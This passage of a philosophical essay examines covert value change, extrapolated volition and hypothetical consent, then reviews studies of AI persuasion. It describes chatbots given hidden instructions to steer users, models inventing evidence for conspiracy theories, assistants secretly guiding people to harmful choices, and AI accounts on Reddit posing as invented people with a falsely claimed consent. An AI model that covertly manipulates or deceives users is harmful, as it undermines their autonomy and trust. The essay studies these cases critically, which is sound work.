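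Rainer Ebert and Koeder nevertheless replied in print that infecting people violates their rights. They also object that most people who avoid red meat eat more poultry and fish, so more animals would suffer and die. If they are right about this, someone who spread the ticks to help animals would instead harm them.

### Does it matter whether the new values are correct?

Suppose the converter is right about the facts and the values. Moral realists think there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone believes or wants. If utilitarianism is one of them, the man with the drug can say he freed Mara from an error.

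She reached the truth by luck, though, because the drug could just as easily have given her a false ethic. She can study the arguments later, but the drug will have inclined her to find them convincing.

Mara may also have missed out on achieving the change herself. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* compares two bad-tempered, dishonest women who want to improve. Alison works on her character for years, while Beth takes a pill that gives her the same character at once. If Beth has achieved less than Alison, it can't be because she didn't consent, since she chose the pill. Mara didn't earn her new values either, and unlike Beth she didn't choose them.

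Being right about ethics doesn't give the man permission to convert Mara covertly, just as a correct diagnosis doesn't let a doctor operate on a patient who refuses. If there are moral truths, one of them may be that people have a claim against covert conversion, in which case he wronged Mara while correcting her ethics. He can avoid this conclusion only if the true morality, like a simple utilitarianism, contains no such claims. So his best defence relies on the view he covertly gave her, which she had no reason to accept when she was devout.

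Anti-realists deny that any moral truths are independent of people's attitudes. If they are correct, the man can't say that he brought Mara closer to such a truth. He used a drug to give her his values because he preferred them to hers. He could still say that Mara was mistaken by her own standards, but he would then have to show what she would want on reflection.

Anti-realists need not condemn someone who covertly changes people's values for a good end, because "leave other people's values alone" is a moral view that they may hold or reject. Without believing that cruelty is wrong independently of what anyone feels about it, someone who hates cruelty can favour secretly drugging torturers to change their values.

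Realism gives a converter only limited support, because realists disagree about what the moral truths are. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* mentions a common criticism of moral enhancement, that people don't agree enough about right and wrong to define moral improvement. This criticism is weaker for values that nearly everyone shares. Mara, for example, believes both before and after her conversion that releasing a plague is wrong.

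Persson and Savulescu mostly want to strengthen motives like these. They want sympathy to increase in response to reasons for it, so that people more often do what they already believe they should. One could defend such a change without first proving any ethical theory, but it would hardly be a conversion. The fear of catastrophe might justify strengthening Mara's aversion to mass murder, but it is no reason to make her a utilitarian who breaks promises.

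### When the right gives way

Few people think a right against covert conversion would hold whatever the consequences. Many think rights have thresholds. A right with a threshold rules out acts that would do somewhat more good than harm, but it can be overridden when enough is at stake. If changing one general's values for a week were certain to prevent a nuclear war, and nothing else would, most people would probably allow it.

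Real converters would be much less certain. Crutchfield thinks that a 50% chance of ultimate harm would be enough to start his programme and that a 0.1% chance wouldn't. But a converter needs to know more than how likely the disaster is. To invoke the threshold, he would need good grounds for believing all of the following:

- The disaster is likely enough if he does nothing.
- The change of values would prevent it, or make it much less likely.
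- Nothing less intrusive would work, including argument, an open programme or better security at laboratories.
- The values of the people he converts make a difference to whether it happens.
- The side effects, including those of being found out, would be less bad than the disaster.

If he is 90% sure of each of these, and they are independent, he should be only about 59% sure of all five (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). He could feel confident at every step and still have about a four in ten chance of lacking the justification he thought he had. He might act anyway if billions of lives were at stake, but he couldn't claim to know that the threshold had been reached.

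It is especially hard to show that covert conversion would change the right people's values. If one person in a million would otherwise release a plague, a universal programme changes the values of 999,999 harmless people to reach that one. Quarantine also confines people who turn out to be healthy, but it ends, and they know it happened.

The harmless people would each benefit from not dying in a plague too, so perhaps they would agree to the programme, in which case someone should ask them. Crutchfield wants secrecy largely because he expects some of them to say no. His programme is therefore more like breaking open a box because its owner would refuse permission than breaking one open because nobody can reach the owner.

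Even a converter with a good enough reason would, like the hiker in the cabin, owe amends to the people he converted. He could start to make them by telling those people the truth once the danger had passed. But Crutchfield also holds that moral enhancement stops working when people know they have had it, so his administrators could not tell anyone what they had done while the danger lasted.

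## Volition: what a person would want with more knowledge

A converter who can't rely on catastrophe or moral truth can still appeal to what Mara herself would want. The man with the drug might say that he only gave her the values she would have reached anyway if she had known more and thought for longer. If so, he didn't impose his ideals on her but brought the change forward by several years. This excuse relies on the attractive idea that influence is legitimate if it moves people towards what they would want with a better understanding.

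### Fred and the two boxes

The best-known version of the idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on artificial intelligence, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In one example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's technical sense, is to have box B. If we hand him box A, he will be disappointed and wish he had chosen the other one.

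Yudkowsky lists different ways we could help Fred if we know where the diamond is, including telling him, letting him look inside both boxes, handing him box B, and quietly moving the diamond into box A. Fred gets his diamond each time, but if we move it, he never learns that he guessed wrong. So knowing Fred's volition doesn't settle what we may do about it.

To work out someone's volition, we have to extrapolate from what they want now. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article in an online reference work, gives three directions in which to do so:

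- **More knowledge.** A friend asks for orange juice, but there is only lemonade in the fridge. You bring the lemonade, because your friend would ask for it if they could see inside.
- **More arguments considered.** Someone wants revenge on the Capulets, but would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation.
- **More self-knowledge**, and perhaps more self-control. Someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes the motive is kindness. A printout of the campaigner's emotions would reveal bitterness towards people who wear them.

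Extrapolation can lead a long way from what someone now thinks. Yudkowsky calls the distance short if the person would readily agree once somebody explained the result, medium if agreement would take extended education and argument, and long if their present self would find the result incomprehensible. The distance is short in the lemonade example but medium at best for Mara's conversion, because no single fact would make a devout woman a utilitarian.

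According to Arbital, what is right for you to do depends on extrapolating your mind as it actually is, so you can't make murder right by taking a pill that makes you approve of it. By the same reasoning, the man with the drug has to extrapolate from the devout Mara, and he can't use the drugged Mara's approval as proof that he guessed correctly.

### Fred already wants the diamond

Fred's desire for a diamond determines which box he would choose if he knew the facts. It is less clear that anything about Mara, who is devout, determines that she would become a utilitarian.

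Mara's faith depends partly on a factual belief, that God exists and has given commands. If this belief is false, a better-informed Mara might abandon her faith as readily as Fred would abandon box A. But she would then have to work out what to want in its place, while Fred only needs information to get what he already wants. Her pity for people in need might lead her to utilitarianism. She might equally decide that promises bind us because other people rely on them, and keep promises that a utilitarian would break.

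A person's conclusion might depend on the order in which she heard the arguments. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013) points out that nobody's brain can hold all the knowledge in the universe, so a machine that predicts what we would want if we knew more must choose what to tell us and when. Someone might become more caring after hearing a hundred heartwarming stories, but less caring after a hundred stories of cruelty.

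Even ten arguments can be presented in 3,628,800 orders. Suppose that 60% of these would make Mara a utilitarian, 30% would lead her to a secular ethic of promises, and 10% would leave her faith intact. Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability "spread", and thinks we should leave people's options open when there is a lot of it. That seems right, but so much spread means that Mara has no settled volition to be a utilitarian. A converter who predicts well enough could pick an order that makes her one, but would then be choosing where she ends up as well as predicting it.

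Somebody also has to decide which arguments count. Arbital excludes influences that merely change minds, such as a pattern of rotating spirals that hacks the brain, and would identify valid arguments by standards we endorse. But Mara, who is devout, may regard any argument for breaking a vow as a temptation, however good its logic. She may never leave her faith if we keep her standards, but replacing them would change her values before the extrapolation starts. Yudkowsky suggests working in stages, asking what Mara would count as wisdom if she knew more, then what that wiser Mara would count as wisdom, and so on.

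### Small steps to a terrible place

Armstrong, a researcher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made up a story to show what can go wrong with such stages. A somewhat altruistic man, also called Armstrong, wants to become more altruistic. He extends his concern to all sentient creatures equally, then to all living things, and finally to inanimate objects. Each change seems rational to him when he makes it, but he ends up destroying all life, which would have appalled him at the start.

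Armstrong argues in *Values determined by "stopping" properties* that experience changes human values and that nobody has thought deeply about every situation, so there is no complete set of current values for a machine to serve. We have to extrapolate, but the proposed methods are defined by where they stop, such as when the person no longer wants to revise their values. A person could meet that condition with bad values as well as good ones.

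Yudkowsky replied in the comments with a joke that concedes the difficulty. In it, he shows the story to a young AI as an example of how not to extrapolate, and the AI asks him to identify the first forbidden step and state the general rule against it. In another commenter's continuation, the programmer admits to not being smart enough to answer and asks for an upgrade, and the AI asks for a general rule for telling which upgrades are safe.

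We could let the first version of Armstrong veto the last, but Lukas Gloor objects in the same discussion that an eighteenth-century man might then have refused black people rights because rights for women would come next. Gloor thinks the first Armstrong should get no vote on the conclusion until he has gone through the arguments. Yudkowsky's essay similarly argues that Americans in 1800, including abolitionists, would have been horrified by America in 2000. The first Armstrong's horror would be entirely justified, though people are sometimes horrified only because they don't understand. We can't distinguish his decline from moral progress by asking whether each step seemed reasonable at the time.

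Mara runs the same risk if honest friends persuade her in stages, but she can stop, go back, or decide she was wrong about where to stop. Someone who installs the final values in her has to know in advance where the extrapolation should end.

Armstrong also worries about a procedure that leads people with very different values to the same few conclusions, because the outcome would then depend more on the procedure than on people's original values. Commenters replied that there might be an objective morality, or that a process of improvement naturally has few good endpoints. They may be right, but a converter who says this is now arguing that the new values are correct rather than that they are Mara's, and being correct doesn't give him permission to install them.

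### From one person to all humanity

Yudkowsky was mainly interested in what a superintelligence should do for everyone. He didn't want its programmers to impose their own moral principles, because those principles might be wrong and programmers have no right to a bigger say than other people. He proposed that it should initially follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more like the people we wish we were, and had developed further together. The machine would work out what these wishes would be, taking into account how people would influence each other, and act where the wishes strongly agreed.

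Agreement in this sense depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted distant extrapolations to have more power to prevent something than to bring it about. If our far-future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, the machine should stop people from destroying cheesecakes but shouldn't fill our lives with them. He soon came to doubt that rules like this belonged in the machine's starting design, but the asymmetry is still a sensible precaution. It counts against giving anyone new values for reasons they can't yet understand.

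In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Bill Hibbard argued that a prediction of what humanity would want is a probability distribution over many possible futures, and that there may be no single volition that holds across all of them. He also thought the theory assumes a final state of human history, although history has always left room for further progress. He found it unclear how the machine would recognise what people want. Yudkowsky ridicules a machine that learns to make people smile and then fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces, but he also expects his own machine to respond when people scream.

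Yudkowsky replies to most of this in his essay. If humanity's wishes don't cohere, the machine is supposed to fail visibly and safely. CEV is only a starting procedure for finding out which procedure we would prefer, so it can replace itself and needn't commit us to a final state. The machine would use detailed models of people's minds, not their facial expressions. The screaming is presumably a figure of speech.

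Hibbard had anticipated the reply about failing safely, and answered that a safe failure wouldn't stop anyone else from building a dangerous machine. He preferred a superintelligence that interacts with humanity continually to one that calculates a final answer in advance. The advantage is that people could object to what was happening to them, not just to what a model predicted. But his machine would aim at people's long-term happiness, and a drug that made everyone glad to have taken it might score very well by that measure.

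Extrapolating the volition of all humanity creates a further problem for Mara, because the result may not be her own volition. Yudkowsky admits that if the extrapolated wishes of 80% of people were selfish, they might outvote the other 20% or make sure that the 20% grew up selfish too, which he calls "a real possibility". He declines to rule this out with a list of rights, because he thinks he would get at least three out of ten wrong and would be imposing his own views on humanity. His main safeguard is a possible "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or switch the machine off.

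Admirably, he doesn't trust himself to write the list. But this proposal would give the minority no protected claim to keep their values. It is hard to see why a predicted majority should be allowed to secretly change Mara's values if a real majority is not.

### Is hypothetical consent any consent at all?

Even if we could predict Mara's own volition exactly, she hasn't consented to anything. Hypothetical consent is what someone would agree to in circumstances that don't hold. John Rawls used a version of it to defend his principles of justice, arguing that rational people would choose them if they didn't know their own talents and tastes. Ronald Dworkin (1973), in *The Original Position*, replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a pale form of a real one.

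In Dworkin's example of a poker game, the players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but another, who is about to win, refuses. The first player can say that the second would have agreed before the game to abandon any hand played with a short deck. But this only points out that the rule is fair, and if it is, the imaginary agreement adds nothing. In another example, you would have sold your painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday you learn that it is valuable. The fact that you would have agreed on Monday doesn't entitle anyone to force you to sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

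Dworkin allows an exception. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, the fact that he would have agreed to a transfusion helps to justify giving him one, even if he later joins a religion that forbids it and condemns the doctor. His will already inclined that way at the time, so he lost nothing because the doctor couldn't ask. The devout Mara was awake and could have been asked, and her will inclined against conversion.

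Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, defends a larger role for hypothetical consent by comparing two unconscious patients who need blood to survive. One is a Christian Scientist whose religion forbids transfusions, and the other is terrified of needles. Both would refuse if they were awake, yet it seems worse to give blood to the Christian Scientist. Enoch argues that this is because her refusal would express a deep commitment that she identifies with, so going against it is a kind of assault on her self. The other patient probably regards his fear as something to overcome.

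This also answers the objection that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the reasons behind it. The doctor may think Christian Science is nonsense, and would have the same reason to hesitate if the patient belonged to another religion with the same rule. So the doctor's reason is what the patient would agree to, whatever her reasons are.

Enoch then separates two concerns we have when we ask for consent. One is nonalienation, which means that a person's life fits her deep commitments. The other is sovereignty, which means that certain decisions are hers to make. If Enoch's daughter won't pass him the salt because she worries about his health, she doesn't threaten any of his deep commitments, but how much salt he eats is still up to him. Hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the concern for nonalienation but not the one for sovereignty, because once a person has made a decision that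 is hers to make, it doesn't matter what she would have decided in other circumstances.

The man with the drug fails on both counts. Mara's faith is much more like Christian Science than like a fear of needles. He may say that she would give it up if she were fully rational, but Enoch supposes the same of the Christian Scientist and still thinks her commitment to her faith matters. Enoch is less sure about a patient who would have lost his faith if he had been awake. That case is closer to Mara's, but Mara, unlike the unconscious patient, could have been asked, and the decision was hers.

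Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion about how people should treat each other. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because we are bad at extrapolating other people's wishes and too fond of interfering for their own good. He thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence, which might be very good at extrapolating. But more accurate extrapolation wouldn't resolve the concern for sovereignty. If Enoch's daughter could predict his blood pressure perfectly, he would have an excellent reason to listen to her, but it would still be his decision how much salt to eat.

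### Three uses of a predicted volition

We can use a prediction of someone's volition in three ways, and they need very different justifications.

Volition can guide us in helping people get what they already want. You bring your friend lemonade because your friend is thirsty, and you tell Fred the diamond is in box B because he wants the diamond. If your friend turns out to want orange juice or nothing, you can put the lemonade back.

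If Mara's colleague expects that she would find the case for utilitarianism convincing, he also has a reason to present it to her. Doing so tests his prediction fairly, because she can find a flaw that he missed. Such a prediction may give Mara a reason to act as well. If she learned that she would probably lose her faith after ten more years of study, she might want to know why. Enoch thinks that the philosopher Cynthia Stark holds a view of this kind, on which what you would agree to can affect your own reasons for acting without directly changing how others may treat you.

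The third use is as a licence to install the predicted values. The argument for it has to look something like this:

1. With more knowledge and better reflection, Mara would be a utilitarian.
2. If someone would hold certain values after such reflection, others may give her those values now without asking her.
3. So others may covertly make Mara a utilitarian.

Premise 1 is a prediction about Mara, while Premise 2 is a moral claim about what other people may do to her. Making the prediction more accurate can't support the moral claim, just as predicting everybody's vote perfectly wouldn't entitle an official to fill in their ballots.

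Premise 2 also leaves out what the better-informed Mara would think of the method. She might be glad to be a utilitarian and still insist that somebody should have asked her. A converter who cared about her volition would have to extrapolate her view of the method too.

Suppose he does, and finds that she would approve of the drug. He should explain it to her if that would be enough for her to agree. If she would agree only after years of argument, he should start arguing, because the devout Mara doesn't yet accept the reasons that would persuade her. Yudkowsky doesn't claim such a licence even for CEV, which he says would have "no moral authority" and wouldn't oblige him to change his opinions to match it.

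Premise 2 seems most plausible in emergencies. In another of Enoch's examples, a stranger is about to step onto an unstable bridge, and you don't share a language, so you hold them back until an interpreter arrives. This is permissible because the stranger would want you to do it if they knew the bridge was unstable. But the stranger already wants to stay alive, you have no time to explain, and once the interpreter explains the danger, you can let go and leave the decision to them. Mara, by contrast, doesn't want to be a utilitarian, has plenty of time to listen, and after taking the drug she never gets the decision back.

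## What experiments with AI show about open and hidden persuasion

Nobody can yet buy the drug in Mara's water, but many people talk every day to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which could argue with her. Researchers have begun to measure how far large language models, the programs behind these chatbots, can change people's minds. In some experiments people could see that the chatbot was arguing for something, and in others it hid this.

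### Chatbots against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the AI moved them.

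| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They may have improved slightly, but the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

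The AI's main advantage seems to be that it provides more information, faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims predicted persuasiveness well for both humans and AI.

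It is less clear why more claims persuade people. A longer list may be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular listener, in which case the AI is just arguing thoroughly. But people may also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. In a 14-minute conversation with 37 claims, listeners have about 23 seconds for each. Nobody can examine many reasons that quickly, so listeners lose some of the control that argument normally leaves them. An AI that argues this way is somewhat like Peter, who overwhelmed his daughter with statistics about law school.

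In the fourth study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

When the researchers questioned participants from the policy studies again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable.

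Even these conversations were not completely open. Participants had agreed to take part and could see that someone was arguing with them, but nobody told them whether it was a person or a machine.

### Eight weeks of stealth

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a better-hidden method. They built a chatbot, had American voters use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with a secret instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (regular, unconditional payments to everyone). It could do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end, people in one of those groups had a single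 conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a yes-or-no vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the hidden persuasion would correspond to a shift of about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation to a shift of about 21 points.

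One reason is that the stealthy chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention. But people whose conversations gave it more chances weren't persuaded any more than the rest. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

The stealthy messages were also rarer, shorter and off topic, so the experiment doesn't show that secrecy itself makes persuasion weak. Hidden persuasion did change opinions in an earlier test on the same platform, where the whole conversation was about the subject. The researchers paid people to discuss social media and gave some of their chatbots a similar hidden instruction to present it favourably. This moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

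Users of the stealthy chatbot were slightly more likely to say that it felt biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it. A company that pushed harder would risk losing customers. But a user can't tell from a vague sense of bias that somebody has looked up her opinion on basic income and set out to reverse it.

### Persuading people of falsehoods

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots could raise people's belief in conspiracy theories about as much as they could lower it. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued for or against it in conversation. Nearly all the theories were false. In the first study, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100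 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The second study used ordinary GPT-4o, which was also about equally persuasive in both directions. In both studies, participants thought the chatbot that misled people gave better arguments and more new information than the one that corrected them.

The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still reduced belief by about 11 points, but raised it by only 4.6, roughly a third of the earlier increase. The increase was smaller partly because GPT-4o failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often arguing against the theory instead as it set out the facts.

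The remaining effect came largely from true statements. The chatbot left out context, or put facts side by side so that they implied something false. Mara's acquaintance may have done the same with his true reports, and a rule against false statements wouldn't have stopped him.

A final study compared four leading models of early 2026 that were all allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. So developers can build a model that resists this kind of misuse, though the other three didn't resist it.

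The researchers also told the misled participants what had happened and had an AI correct the false claims. In the first study, these participants ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. That is encouraging for false beliefs, but correction may be less effective at reversing changes in values, since the drugged Mara was still glad after she learned everything.

### Manipulative technique and success

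In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people an AI assistant to help with imaginary decisions about purchases or personal conflicts. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Some assistants tried to help, others secretly steered users towards a harmful option, and a third group did the same using a list of psychological tactics.

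In the personal conflicts, people switched to a harmful option about 42% of the time with either manipulative assistant, and 13% of the time with the helpful one. For purchases, they switched about 60% of the time with the manipulative assistants, while the paper gives both 28% and 36% for the helpful one. Most people still called the manipulative assistants helpful. No real money or friendships were at stake, so participants may have been less careful than usual.

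The list of tactics made little difference to how often people switched. Google DeepMind's researchers found something similar with far more people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, investments and health supplements. Two versions of the model had a hidden goal. One was told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The other had no such instructions and was told not to deceive anyone. A third group of participants read one-sided information cards instead.

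In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's responses and 8.8% of the second's contained a manipulative technique. Yet the two versions were often about equally successful at changing what people believed or did. People were somewhat less likely to change their minds in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, though this is only a correlation.

Akbulut and colleagues measure two harms separately. Process harm occurs whenever a model tries to subvert someone's reasoning, even if it fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt works and the result is bad for the person. Either measure alone would miss cases, because many manipulative attempts fail and some effective persuasion doesn't use manipulative techniques.

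### The experiment on Reddit

Unlike the participants in these experiments, the users of r/ChangeMyView did not know they were in a study. On this Reddit forum, which has almost four million members, people post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to comments that change their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there.

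404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than 1,700 of these comments. The accounts posed as a rape survivor, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. For some replies, a separate AI first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* quotes instructions that forbade the AI to lie about facts and real events but allowed it to "make up a persona". According to iAfrica, the instructions also included the false claim that the users had given informed consent.

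The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports results for 478 of the original 1,061 posts, leaving out the rest because they were later deleted. Personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, and comments in the forum's usual style 9%, compared with about 3% for human comments. Willison points out that the comparison with humans may be unfair, because people who can invent a life story might also do better than people who stick to their own. A delta also doesn't show that someone's view has changed permanently.

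The moderators learned of the experiment only when it was over. In their announcement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), they said that the forum bans undisclosed AI and that they would have refused permission. They objected to the false identities and the profiling. They also complained that the ethics commission had approved "values based arguments" and that the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. They asked for an apology and for the results to stay unpublished.

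The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but defended the study. They said that people on the forum ask for arguments against their own views, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was too important to leave unstudied. The university formally warned the principal investigator but called the risks minimal. Its ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules, but this advice wasn't binding, according to the AI Incident Database. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers later said they regretted the discomfort they had caused and wouldn't publish the study.

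The researchers are right that the users had invited arguments. Users knew that commenters would try to change their minds, so both the influence and its immediate aim were open. But they didn't know that a machine was writing to them, that it had invented the experiences it described, that it might have profiled them, or that the comments were part of an experiment. Because a survivor's testimony is evidence only if the survivor exists, users couldn't properly assess what they were reading.

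The need for secrecy is a weaker defence. The researchers could have asked for volunteers willing to meet undisclosed AI at some point in the following months, much as Velez and colleagues warned participants that they might encounter persuasive information. The researchers could at least have asked the moderators. The moderators couldn't have consented for each user, but they could have said whether the forum's rules allowed the experiment, and expecting them to refuse was no reason not to ask.

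The experiment may also have harmed the forum. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether people will still trust that they aren't talking to bots, and whether the forum can do its job if they don't. This loss of trust would affect even users who never encountered one of the accounts.

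### Weak effects and real complaints

We can learn little from these experiments about whether AI could convert Mara. Most of them measure opinions about policies, conspiracy theories or purchases, and a new claim about the cost of basic income can change someone's mind about it without changing what they care about. To detect a change in a whole value system, researchers would have to ask about people's deepest values and probably follow them for years. The stealth experiment also suggests that effects measured in surveys can be much larger than those in ordinary use, although a determined company could try harder than those researchers did. Even if the average shift is tiny, a few people could have changed a great deal.

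If Mara's complaint is that someone significantly changed her mind, a weak effect is a good answer, because an attempt that leaves her mind as it was doesn't infringe a right against significant interference with it. But suppose a company secretly gives its chatbot the instruction about basic income, and Mara asks it for help with her household budget. It helps, and adds two sentences that it chose because she disagrees with them. She can object that the company used her request for advice to try to change her mind, even if the attempt failed, though she would have more to object to if it had succeeded.

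If the volunteers in the stealth experiment had read the same two sentences as Mara and been just as unmoved, they would have much less to complain about than she does, because they had agreed that they might encounter persuasive information. The size of the effect can't explain this difference, since it is the same in both cases.

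## A superintelligence that can predict what will convince us

The chatbots in those experiments made their case as a person would, without being able to tell beforehand how a particular listener would respond. The superintelligence on Mara's sixth route correctly predicts how she will respond to every sentence before it says any of them.

The colleague's argument is rational persuasion as Akbulut et al. describe it, because his goal is open and he succeeds only if his evidence withstands Mara's scrutiny. He has to wait to find out what she thinks of his premises. The superintelligence could also fit this description by stating its goal and offering only evidence that withstands her scrutiny. But it would know the outcome in advance, because it chose a conversation that it predicted would convince her.

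### 5,040 true speeches

Suppose ten true facts bear on whether Mara should keep her religious ethic, and she has time to hear four. Choosing four facts and the order to tell them in gives 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possible speeches. Suppose 504 of them would make her a utilitarian and the other 4,536 would leave her devout.

The colleague doesn't know which speeches would make Mara a utilitarian, so he tells her the four facts that strike him as most important. The superintelligence does know, so it can pick one of the 504 that would, or one of the others if it wants her to stay devout. Either way, it will have chosen her values, even if she checks every sentence and finds it true.

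Keeping quiet doesn't avoid the problem, because silence is a 5,041st option and the machine can predict that it will leave Mara devout. The machine could instead pick a speech at random, which would give her a one in ten chance of conversion. Nobody would then have chosen her values, but she would get a worse explanation than any decent teacher could give her, because the facts in it wouldn't have been chosen for their importance.

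A better way out is to choose the speech for reasons unrelated to its effect on Mara's values. The machine could tell her the four most relevant facts in the clearest order, and do so even if that speech had the opposite effect. It would foresee the result without aiming at it, like a doctor who tells a patient about a tumour knowing that the news will frighten him. So the trouble starts when the machine uses its prediction to choose the speech. Prediction alone doesn't turn argument into manipulation. But "relevant" and "clear" are loose standards. If thirty speeches are about equally clear, a machine with even a slight preference about Mara's values could always pick the one most likely to produce the values it prefers, and nobody could tell from a transcript.

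Perfect reasoning wouldn't protect Mara either. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes a game in which a sender tries to influence a fully rational receiver. The sender can't pay the receiver or change what the receiver stands to gain, and can only choose what information to provide. A small example shows how much power that is. Mara will give to a charity only if she thinks it at least 50% likely to work, and at present she thinks it 30% likely. The machine wants her to give. It designs a test that passes every charity that works and also three in seven of those that don't, and it tells her exactly this. The chance of a pass is then

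0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

and the chance that a charity works if it passes is 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5, which is just enough. Mara gives 60% of the time, although a thorough test would have led her to give only 30% of the time. She knew the aim and the method and made no mistake. By her own reckoning she is no worse off than with no test at all, but she got none of the benefit of a thorough one.

A real superintelligence might have less power than this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that it is often hard to give people new ethical or political beliefs even when they can't think of a counterargument. Perhaps none of the 5,040 speeches would convince Mara. But a machine could use more than one evening and four facts, and many people would pay for its services. The same paper estimates that the world spends perhaps ten billion dollars a year on propaganda and hundreds of billions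 on digital advertising.

### If an AI could convince anyone of anything

Most people object to brainwashing, but hardly anybody objects to a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone who disagrees with them. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, asks what we should think if the two turn out to be the same thing. Among humans, mild methods usually have mild effects. A quiet chat seldom changes someone's life drastically, whereas keeping them awake for twenty days and repeating the same message might. A superintelligence could cause that drastic a change through a short, pleasant conversation.

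*Hacking humans* distinguishes three things people might mean by an AI "hacking" a person. The AI could get the person to do one particular thing, change what they value, or overwhelm their independence so completely that they become a weak extension of the AI. A safeguard might stop one of these but not another. For example, a ten-minute limit on conversations might keep an AI from overwhelming Mara's independence but still give it time to persuade her to hand over her savings.

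In the discussion of that post, Armstrong suggested a test. If an AI could, under certain conditions, convince any human of any belief, then those conditions don't restrain the AI, and the process probably isn't tracking the truth.

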